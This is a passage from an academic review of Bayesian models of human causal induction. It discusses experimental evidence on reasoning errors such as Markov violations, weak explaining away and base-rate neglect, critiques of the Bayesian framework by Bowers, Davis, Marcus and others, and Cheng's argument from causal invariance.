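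That seems to conflict with other evidence that people keep several graphs in mind. Ambuehl and colleagues cite an experiment by Samuel Gershman in which people learned how a cue and its context were related to an outcome, then made predictions for new combinations. A Bayesian model that weighed several possible structures explained their predictions well. An experiment by Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) suggests how both findings could be right. Participants knew that one of two models determined an outcome, and which was more likely. When they saw what each model predicted, they combined the predictions. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, they used only the more likely model, although they acknowledged that the other might be true. So a person may rely on one graph to save effort, not because they are certain it is right.

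### Judgments from a known graph

People also make mistakes when the experimenter supplies the graph. In 2014, Bob Rehder told participants that three variables formed a chain. The Markov condition implies that once the middle variable is known, the first gives no further information about the last. But participants judged the last more likely when the first was present, even when they knew the state of the middle variable. When two effects had a common cause, participants used one effect to predict the other even though they knew whether the cause was present. They also treated independent causes of a common effect as if the causes tended to occur together. Giving the variables abstract names did not remove these errors, and Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that time pressure does not explain them.

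People also explain away too weakly. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick had people read an essay in favour of Fidel Castro and told them there was a 50% chance that the writer had chosen which side to take. Otherwise the writer had been told which side to take, with each side equally likely. Suppose a reader thinks that 30% of such writers favour Castro, and that writers who choose their side always express their own view. A writer who favours Castro then produces a favourable essay with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and one who does not with probability 0.25. The essay should therefore raise the probability that the writer favours Castro from 0.30 to 0.56. If the reader then learns that the writer was following an instruction, the probability should fall back to 0.30.

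Readers' belief that the writer favoured Castro weakened when they learned of the instruction. Across many experiments of this kind, such beliefs usually weaken, as the causal graph implies, but less than they should. Sometimes they do not weaken at all.

People do respect the Markov condition in some settings. In a deterministic task, Abigail Sussman and Daniel Oppenheimer found that people put nearly all the weight on the variable that made the other irrelevant. About two thirds of Ambuehl and Thysen's participants consistently recognised that holding the middle variable of a chain fixed makes the first and last independent. Participants in these studies had either large amounts of data or relations without noise, and the variables were abstract. Violations are common when the relations are probabilistic and people have to keep the graph in their heads.

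### Hidden mechanisms or biased samples

Some apparent errors may be correct inferences from a richer causal graph than the one in the experimenter's instructions. For example, someone told that jogging improves fitness and causes weight loss may also know that cycling does both, so they can correctly treat fitness as a sign of weight loss even among people who don't jog.

Juhwa Park and Sloman tested this explanation in 2013 by changing the mechanism while keeping the stated graph the same. In one example, living in Africa leads people to wear sunglasses and long sleeves. Some participants read that people wear both to protect against intense sun. Others read that the sunglasses protect against the sun and the sleeves against malaria. The table gives average judgments, across several such examples, of how likely one effect is when the cause is present.

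| Mechanism | Cause present | Cause present, other effect absent | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both effects | 75.8 | 66.5 | 9.3 |
| Separate for each effect | 75.1 | 72.0 | 3.1 |

According to the stated graph, neither judgment should drop. But if the two effects share a mechanism, the absence of one is evidence that the mechanism has failed, which makes the other less likely. Even rare failures can lower the judgment considerably. If the mechanism works in 96% of cases, and each effect follows in 79% of those, the probability of an effect is 0.76 at first and 0.66 once the other is absent, almost exactly what the participants said. So hidden mechanisms can justify most of the drop in the top row. They explain the remaining three points less easily, unless people imagined some further link between sunglasses and mosquitoes.

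Another explanation is that people calculate correctly from a biased set of imagined cases. In the model that Zachary Davis and Rehder proposed in 2020, a person first imagines a case in which every variable is present or every variable is absent. The person then considers changing one variable, and is more likely to accept the change if the graph makes the new case more probable. The person repeats this for a while, then counts the imagined cases. A very long series would contain each kind of case in the right proportion, but a short one contains too many cases that resemble the starting points. Ivar Kolvoort and colleagues have since developed the idea further.

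The two barometers from the start of the report show how much this one bias could explain. We can extend each barometer's 1,000 days with 100 imagined days on which three conditions are all present and 100 on which they are all absent. The conditions are low pressure, a low reading and a storm for the unreliable barometer, and low pressure, a stuck needle and a low reading for the better one.

| Judgment | Correct | With the extra days |
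|---|---|---|
| Storm, if pressure and reading are both low | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Storm, if pressure is low but the reading is not | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Low pressure, after a low reading | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Low pressure, after a low reading and finding the needle stuck | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Needle stuck, if pressure is low | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Needle stuck, if pressure is not low | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The top two rows violate the Markov condition, the middle two show weak explaining away, and the bottom two make independent causes look related. People make the same errors, and a single mistake produces all of them.

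However, if people err because they imagine only a few cases, they should make bigger errors when hurried, and researchers have not found that time pressure is responsible for the errors. People might imagine equally few cases however much time they have, but then lack of time isn't what limits them. Sampling from the stated graph also predicts the same drop in both of Park and Sloman's conditions, because the variables and arrows were the same. The two explanations may each be partly right, with hidden mechanisms accounting for the larger drop and biased sampling for the smaller one. Ambuehl and colleagues know of no account widely accepted as fitting all the results.

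### Forgotten causes and base rates

People also leave out causes they know about. In *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, participants learned about invented categories, such as a kind of star whose high density gives it many planets. They learned how often the cause produced the effect and how often other causes did. Under the noisy-OR, the probability of the effect depends on both rates.

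| Strength of the cause | Effect without the cause | Correct probability with the cause | If other causes are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| 40% | 75% | 85% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% | 85% | 80% |
| 80% | 75% | 95% | 80% |

Participants neglected the other causes even when they could see a diagram of the causal relations. When they learned whether the other causes were present or absent, and no longer had to allow for both possibilities, their answers came close to the correct ones.

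People who neglect alternative causes can become less confident in an outcome after seeing weak evidence for it. In a study by Fernbach and colleagues, some people read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate before the 2010 American elections. They were less willing to bet on the Republicans winning the House of Representatives than people who had read nothing. Those who read about the endorsement apparently judged how much it could achieve and forgot everything else in the party's favour.

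In Park and Sloman's experiment and the one with the invented categories, the researchers changed the feature they thought was responsible for people's judgments, and the judgments changed with it. Without such a test, one could explain away any departure from the Bayesian model by saying that people had added or dropped a cause.

Base-rate neglect, a well-known reasoning error, may come from the same source. Suppose 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 10% of women without cancer also test positive. Among 1,000 women, eight with cancer and 99 without it test positive, so the probability of cancer after a positive test is 8/107, or about 7%. People often give a much higher figure, as if they had ignored how rare cancer is.

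Krynski and Tenenbaum propose that people neglect the base rate because they reason from a causal graph and can't find a place in it for one of the numbers. The obvious graph has an arrow from cancer to a positive test, and the 10% false-positive rate doesn't describe that arrow or any other cause in the graph. If people are told that harmless cysts cause the false positives, the 10% describes a second cause. The positive test is then a common effect of cancer and cysts, and people can see that a cyst might explain it. They neglect the base rate less in this version, although the arithmetic is the same.

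In six experiments on this idea, Krynski found that people use statistics better when each number clearly corresponds to part of a causal model. The result favours the causal account over the view that people can't handle probabilities. It also fits the evidence on explaining away, since a story with cysts can improve people's answers even if they give the cysts too little weight. But a version of the problem that explains where false positives come from is also more concrete and perhaps easier to understand, so some of the improvement might have nothing to do with causes.

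### Whole systems of belief

Most of these experiments test one judgment at a time. People could get each judgment roughly right and still hold a set of beliefs that no single causal graph could produce. Ambuehl and Huang tested for this in 2025, using a theory by the economist Ran Spiegler in which people fit the wrong graph to accurate data.

In Spiegler's example, a person takes a supplement that hides a symptom of a disease but doesn't affect the disease. The person believes in a causal chain in which the supplement removes the symptom and the symptom causes the disease. Suppose the disease is present on half of all days, the person takes the supplement on 50 days out of 100, and the symptom appears whenever the disease is present and the person has not taken the supplement.

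| | Disease and symptom | Disease without symptom | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| No supplement | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The disease is equally common with and without the supplement. But a person who fits the chain to the data from these days sees that the disease is always present with the symptom and present on a third of the days without it. They also see that the supplement removes the symptom, so they conclude that the probability of disease is 2/3 without the supplement and 1/3 with it. If they had never taken the supplement, the same reasoning would have made it look like a complete cure. It seems less effective the more often they take it, and Spiegler uses this in his theory to predict how often people will end up taking it.

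Anyone who believes in this chain must also believe that the supplement makes no difference once the symptom is fixed. Ambuehl and Huang proved that the chain is the only graph that could lead someone with such data to think the supplement works, but they found that people's beliefs did not meet the chain's condition. The beliefs also violated the conditions for people who are unsure which graph is right and whose beliefs combine several graphs. When the researchers changed the probabilities, people's choices moved in the direction the theory implies, but by much less than predicted.

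Many participants also thought effects were only about a quarter of their true size. This underestimation alone doesn't explain why their beliefs failed the test, because an effect that should be zero would still be zero after shrinking. A violation of the Markov condition like the one in Rehder's chains would explain the failure better.

The Bayesian account does not easily explain the shrinking either. A learner who expects most effects to be small would underestimate them after seeing limited data, but Yeung and Griffiths found that people expect candidate causes to be strong. The type of data may matter more. Ambuehl and Huang used variables with only two values, so each observation carried little information. In a 2025 experiment with continuous causes and effects, Rehder found no reliable difference between people's average estimates and the true effect sizes, although individuals differed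 widely.

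## What kind of claim the Bayesian account makes

Whether the errors in the last section count against the Bayesian account depends on what the account claims. It could claim that people reach an ideal learner's conclusions, that their conclusions are rational, or that their minds calculate with Bayes' rule. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Students who saw pencil *a* set off the super-lead detector by itself rated pencil *b* as an ideal learner would, but a shortcut could have given them the same answer. If someone believes that headaches never clear up without treatment, they reason correctly when they give the Amazonian herb a causal power of 0.75, but they are still wrong about the herb.

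| Claim | Griffiths and Tenenbaum's position | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| People reach the conclusions of an ideal learner who has the same data | They assert it | People's judgments of different sets of data |
| People's conclusions are rational | They hold that the conclusions follow from a person's causal theory, and are reliable only if the theory is true | People's judgments, compared with how the world works |
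| People's minds calculate with Bayes' rule | They take no position | Speed, memory and the order of learning |

Griffiths and Tenenbaum aim for models that reach "the same conclusions from the same data" as people. They expect that association, rules of thumb or deliberate hypothesis testing could each work well on particular tasks. They suggest that a mind might approximate the full calculation by keeping a few randomly chosen hypotheses and updating them as data arrive. They call their framework "not strictly normative" because good reasoning from a wrong theory can produce false beliefs even after long experience.

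Other statements go further. An earlier abstract by Tenenbaum and Griffiths describes causal inferences as explicable "as Bayesian computations", which a reader could easily take as a claim about how the mind works. Gopnik's *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds* explicitly proposes that Bayesian inference is one mechanism by which children learn causal models.

### Fitting any result

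Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, object that modellers can adjust priors and likelihoods until a Bayesian model fits whatever people do. In one of their examples, objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is poor, and Bayesian modellers explained this by supposing that people expect most things to move slowly. Other researchers then found that fast objects can seem faster in poor contrast. Two modellers replied that a prior with a rise at high speeds could fit that result too.

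Marcus and Davis (2013) make a similar complaint about likelihoods. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had asked people to guess the length of a poem from the position of a friend's favourite line, and assumed that any line was equally likely to be the favourite. In an online collection of favourite passages, most were first or last lines, and a model that accounts for this makes very different predictions. Marcus and Davis also suspect researchers of choosing tasks that suit their models. A model in which people apply Newtonian physics to slightly noisy perceptions predicted their judgments of whether towers of blocks would fall. The same model implies that people always solve balance-beam problems, but many people get them wrong.

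Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that experiments can refute a particular model but not a framework for building models. They say the same of the germ theory of disease and of evolution by natural selection. A framework fails when its models need constant patching and make few new predictions that turn out to be right. They add that every kind of model has adjustable parts, and that those in Bayesian models are at least explicit.

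Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) replied to Marcus and Davis in *Relevant and Robust*. In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis concede its point that the Bayesian models of communication had all used the same rule for turning probabilities into choices. They are not persuaded by the remark that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis". If several analyses are optimal, each under its own assumptions, they want a principle for choosing among them. For one experiment with infants and squeaky toys, they counted more than 7,500 Bayesian models that seemed equally well motivated.

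None of the models that Marcus and Davis criticized in 2013 concerns causal induction, so their objections still have to be tested against the Bayesian account of it. In one of Buehner and Cheng's tables, six of eight viruses mutated with the ray and six of eight without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.74 for an arrow from ray to mutation. A modeller could get a probability of 0.90 for the arrow from this table with a prior of 0.92, or a probability of 0.10 with a prior of 0.13. But the modeller has to use the same prior for all 15 tables, and changing it never changes how the model ranks them. If people's ratings of the rays that made no difference had risen as mutation became rarer, no prior probability of an arrow could have made the model fit that trend.

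The choice of functional form gives the modeler more freedom to fit the data. The noisy-AND-NOT would have fitted that rise, and the generic form would have fitted a peak in the middle. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reduced this freedom by asking separate groups about causing, preventing and differing, because the question determines the form before any ratings are collected.

The objection is weakest against the super-pencil experiment. The training fixed *p*, and for any value of *p* the deterministic theory implies that the rating of *b* should return to its starting value, which it did almost exactly.

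Elsewhere the objection succeeds. Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the number 12 for the exploding cans, and three of the five numbers for the balls on sticks, to fit the answers they were explaining. The step from a probability to an answer is also loose. Take two of the experiments with four-year-olds:

| Block | Probability under the theory | Children who said "blicket" | If they say yes as often as it is probable | If they always give the likelier answer |
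|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*, after *a* works alone | 0.41 | 34% | 41% | 0% |
| Either block of a new pair that has worked together | 0.55 | 87% | 55% | 100% |

One rule fits the top row and the other fits the bottom row, so a modeller who could choose between them for each experiment would make the theory look more successful than it is.

Marcus and Davis also distrust any claim that participants were answering a different question from the one asked, unless strong independent evidence supports it. Griffiths and Tenenbaum make such a claim when they say that people who rated a ray's strength were judging whether it had any effect. They have some independent evidence, because answers came closer to causal power when the question could only be about strength. They have none for their reading of the participants whose ratings followed ΔP.

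Griffiths and Tenenbaum's 2009 case studies cover tables of causes and effects, simple machines, and coincidences in space and time. They do not include Lagnado and Sloman's rocket task, in which students chose a graph that the data had almost ruled out. A general theory of causal induction should apply to that task too.

Bayesian causal models can make wrong predictions. The sparse-and-strong prior fitted people's judgments about whether a cause exists, but it did much worse than a uniform prior on the judgments of causal strength in Yeung and Griffiths's study. This counts against the charge that such models can fit any result, though it also shows how important it is to measure priors separately.

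### Explanation without a mechanism

Marr's computational level is the first of three. The second covers the representations and steps a system uses, and the third covers the physical machinery that carries them out. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised Bayesian work for staying at the first level. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied that nobody holds the position Jones and Love attack, and that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about mental steps and the brain.

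Griffiths, Chater and colleagues compare their models to the aerodynamics of bird flight, which explains why wings work without describing muscle or bone. They don't think people compute ideal solutions, since for most realistic problems that would take far too long. But if people's behaviour resembles an ideal solution, that may explain why they behave as they do. Even a complete description of the mind's mechanisms would not explain why it has those mechanisms and not others.

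Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, answer that if supporters claim neither that people are nearly optimal nor that minds approximate Bayes' rule, they give up most of what made the approach exciting. It is then unclear what a Bayesian analysis adds to a good model of the mental steps. Bowers and Davis would be impressed by a surprising prediction that other models miss.

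One contribution of the analysis to the study of causal induction is the discovery that ΔP and causal power estimate the same quantity under different functional forms. Griffiths and colleagues offer this as an example of what psychologists miss when they think only about mechanisms.

The Bayesian account can also be used to work out what people must bring to a problem. An ideal learner makes the best use of the data, so if people are justifiably more certain than an ideal learner without prior knowledge would be, they must have prior knowledge. Suppose a block makes the blicket detector light up once. A learner who starts from even odds and allows causes to have any strength would put the probability that the block is a cause at 0.60, but four-year-olds seem to be nearly certain after a few such trials.

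But the result depends on what counts as data. If the learner also counts *m* moments when the empty machine stayed dark, the likelihood ratio for the arrow becomes (*m* + 3)/2. Ten such moments raise the probability to 0.87, and 35 raise it to 0.95. So some of the children's confidence could come from having watched an idle machine. The argument also doesn't show that children hold anything as elaborate as a theory, because a habit of jumping to conclusions about machines would have the same effect.

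Bowers and Davis's objection is strongest where people make errors. The ideal solution shows that the students misjudged the rocket, but not why. It also doesn't explain why people revise a graph one or two links at a time. Explaining this takes a model of the steps people follow, such as the link editor.

### Simpler rules that predict as well

Bowers and Davis point out that any sensible strategy will usually agree with the ideal one, so a close fit to the ideal is weak evidence that people use it. In causal induction, a simple weighted sum of the four cells of the contingency table has matched people's ratings slightly better than the Bayesian model. Griffiths and Tenenbaum accept that better models of single tasks are possible, and ask readers to judge their framework by its usefulness across many settings.

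That standard is reasonable if the rules do fail to carry over. People rating how well a chemical prevents a virus and people rating how well it causes one interpret the same table in almost opposite ways, so a weighted sum needs new weights for each question. *Causal Learning and Inference as a Rational Process* (Holyoak and Cheng, 2011) describes a clearer case from Waldmann. Participants first learned that one cue predicted an outcome, then saw that cue always paired with a second one, followed by the same outcome. Participants who were told that the cues caused the outcome rated the second cue as less predictive, while those who were told that the cues were effects of a common cause rated both equally. A rule that only counts which events occur together cannot produce this difference.

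Waldmann's result, though, is evidence that people use causal graphs, which they could do without Bayesian arithmetic. The ratings of pencils *a*, *b* and *c*, made when no trial had proved anything, are better evidence for something like the arithmetic. They also come close to the surprising prediction that Bowers and Davis ask for, since the rating of *b* fell after a trial that didn't involve it.

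Griffiths and colleagues also object that separate rules may contradict each other. Someone might judge Berlin larger than Hamburg because Berlin is a capital, and use another rule to conclude that capitals are usually smaller than other cities. The laws of probability forbid such combinations. But Ambuehl and Huang found that people's causal beliefs did not fit together in the way that either a single graph or a mixture of graphs would require. The need for coherence may therefore be a good reason for people to reason as Bayesians, but it is poor evidence that they do.

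### A conclusion is only as good as its theory

Even if people reasoned perfectly from their theories, they could be badly wrong. Suppose a medicine does nothing, but people with mild illnesses are more likely to take it. Mild cases make up 80% of those who take it and 20% of those who don't, and 80% of mild cases recover, compared with 30% of severe ones. Then 70% of the takers recover, compared with 40% of the others. A learner whose theory excludes hidden common causes will calculate a causal power of 0.5. With 100 patients in each group, the data favour an arrow from the medicine to recovery by more than 2,000 to 1, and further records of the same kind make the learner more certain.

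How long such a mistake lasts depends on the theory. If the theory excludes the hidden cause, the true graph has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. If the true graph has a prior of 1%, records like these still won't help much, because both graphs can reproduce the two recovery rates. An experiment that assigns the medicine at random would help, since 55% should then recover in each group. If the learner keeps the old estimates of strength, about 50 patients per group would make the two graphs equally probable on average, and about 100 would favour the true one by 99 to 1. An unlikely hypothesis can quickly overtake its rivals when it makes different predictions. If each observation is twice as probable under it, 20 observations cancel odds of a million to one against it.

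Ichien and Cheng describe a more vivid false conclusion, from experiments by Armel and Ramachandran. Someone taps and strokes a visible rubber hand in time with the participant's own hidden hand, and the participant comes to feel the touch in the rubber hand. The illusion also works with a table top. When the experimenters threatened the hand or the table, participants winced and sweated. Ichien and Cheng analyse such causal impressions as simple deductions: effects have causes, only one candidate is present, so that candidate is the cause. The deduction is valid, but its conclusion is false here because the real cause is hidden.

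The Bayesian account leaves Hume's problem of induction largely unsolved. Suppose one hypothesis is that a switch will always turn on the light, and another is that it will do so until midnight tonight and never again. Both assign the same probability to every result so far, so a million successes leave their relative odds unchanged. People expect the light to come on tomorrow only because they favoured the first hypothesis from the start. A higher-level theory can supply that preference, but then the theory itself needs justifying. Hume thought the preference was a habit that no argument could justify.

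In *Theory-based Bayesian models of inductive reasoning*, Tenenbaum, Kemp and Shafto separate this logical problem from the practical problem of how children learn so much from so few examples. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's account addresses the practical problem by explaining how people can be right after seeing very little, if their theories resemble the way the world works. Any reason it gives them to trust those theories depends on a further assumption.

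### Invariance as a rational requirement

Cheng and her colleagues start from the same problem but look for the assumption that any useful causal learning would need. Ichien and Cheng quote Hume's warning that if the course of nature may change, "all experience becomes useless", and they answer it with causal invariance.

Holyoak and Cheng compare causal learning with seeing a cube. Infinitely many solid shapes could produce the same flat image on the retina, and the visual system settles on the simplest one. Similarly, a learner could divide an observed result among its causes in many ways, and causal invariance, together with a preference for simplicity, narrows the search. They argue that without causal invariance, neither everyday learners nor people using standard statistical inference would even be aiming for beliefs that carry over to new situations. They hold that causal learning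 is rational because it is accurate, flexible and coherent, and that people infer the most invariant relations they can because those relations serve their goals.

The justification differs from Griffiths and Tenenbaum's. In their account, a functional form is a belief, and people are right to rely on it if it is true. Cheng's learner doesn't need to believe that causes are usually invariant. Looking for invariant causes makes sense even if they are rare, because other causal beliefs would be of little use outside the situations that produced them.

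That is a good reason to search for invariance, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed, and it isn't enough to choose between the two light switches. A person could describe the second switch as having one unchanging property, that of working until midnight, and so call it invariant too. Ichien and Cheng could reply that this description is needlessly complicated, but they would then be relying on a preference for simple hypotheses, which is itself a prior. Bayesians can accept Cheng's requirement as a reason to give invariant causes a high prior. Her argument also explains why a learner should want such a prior, which Bayes' rule does not.
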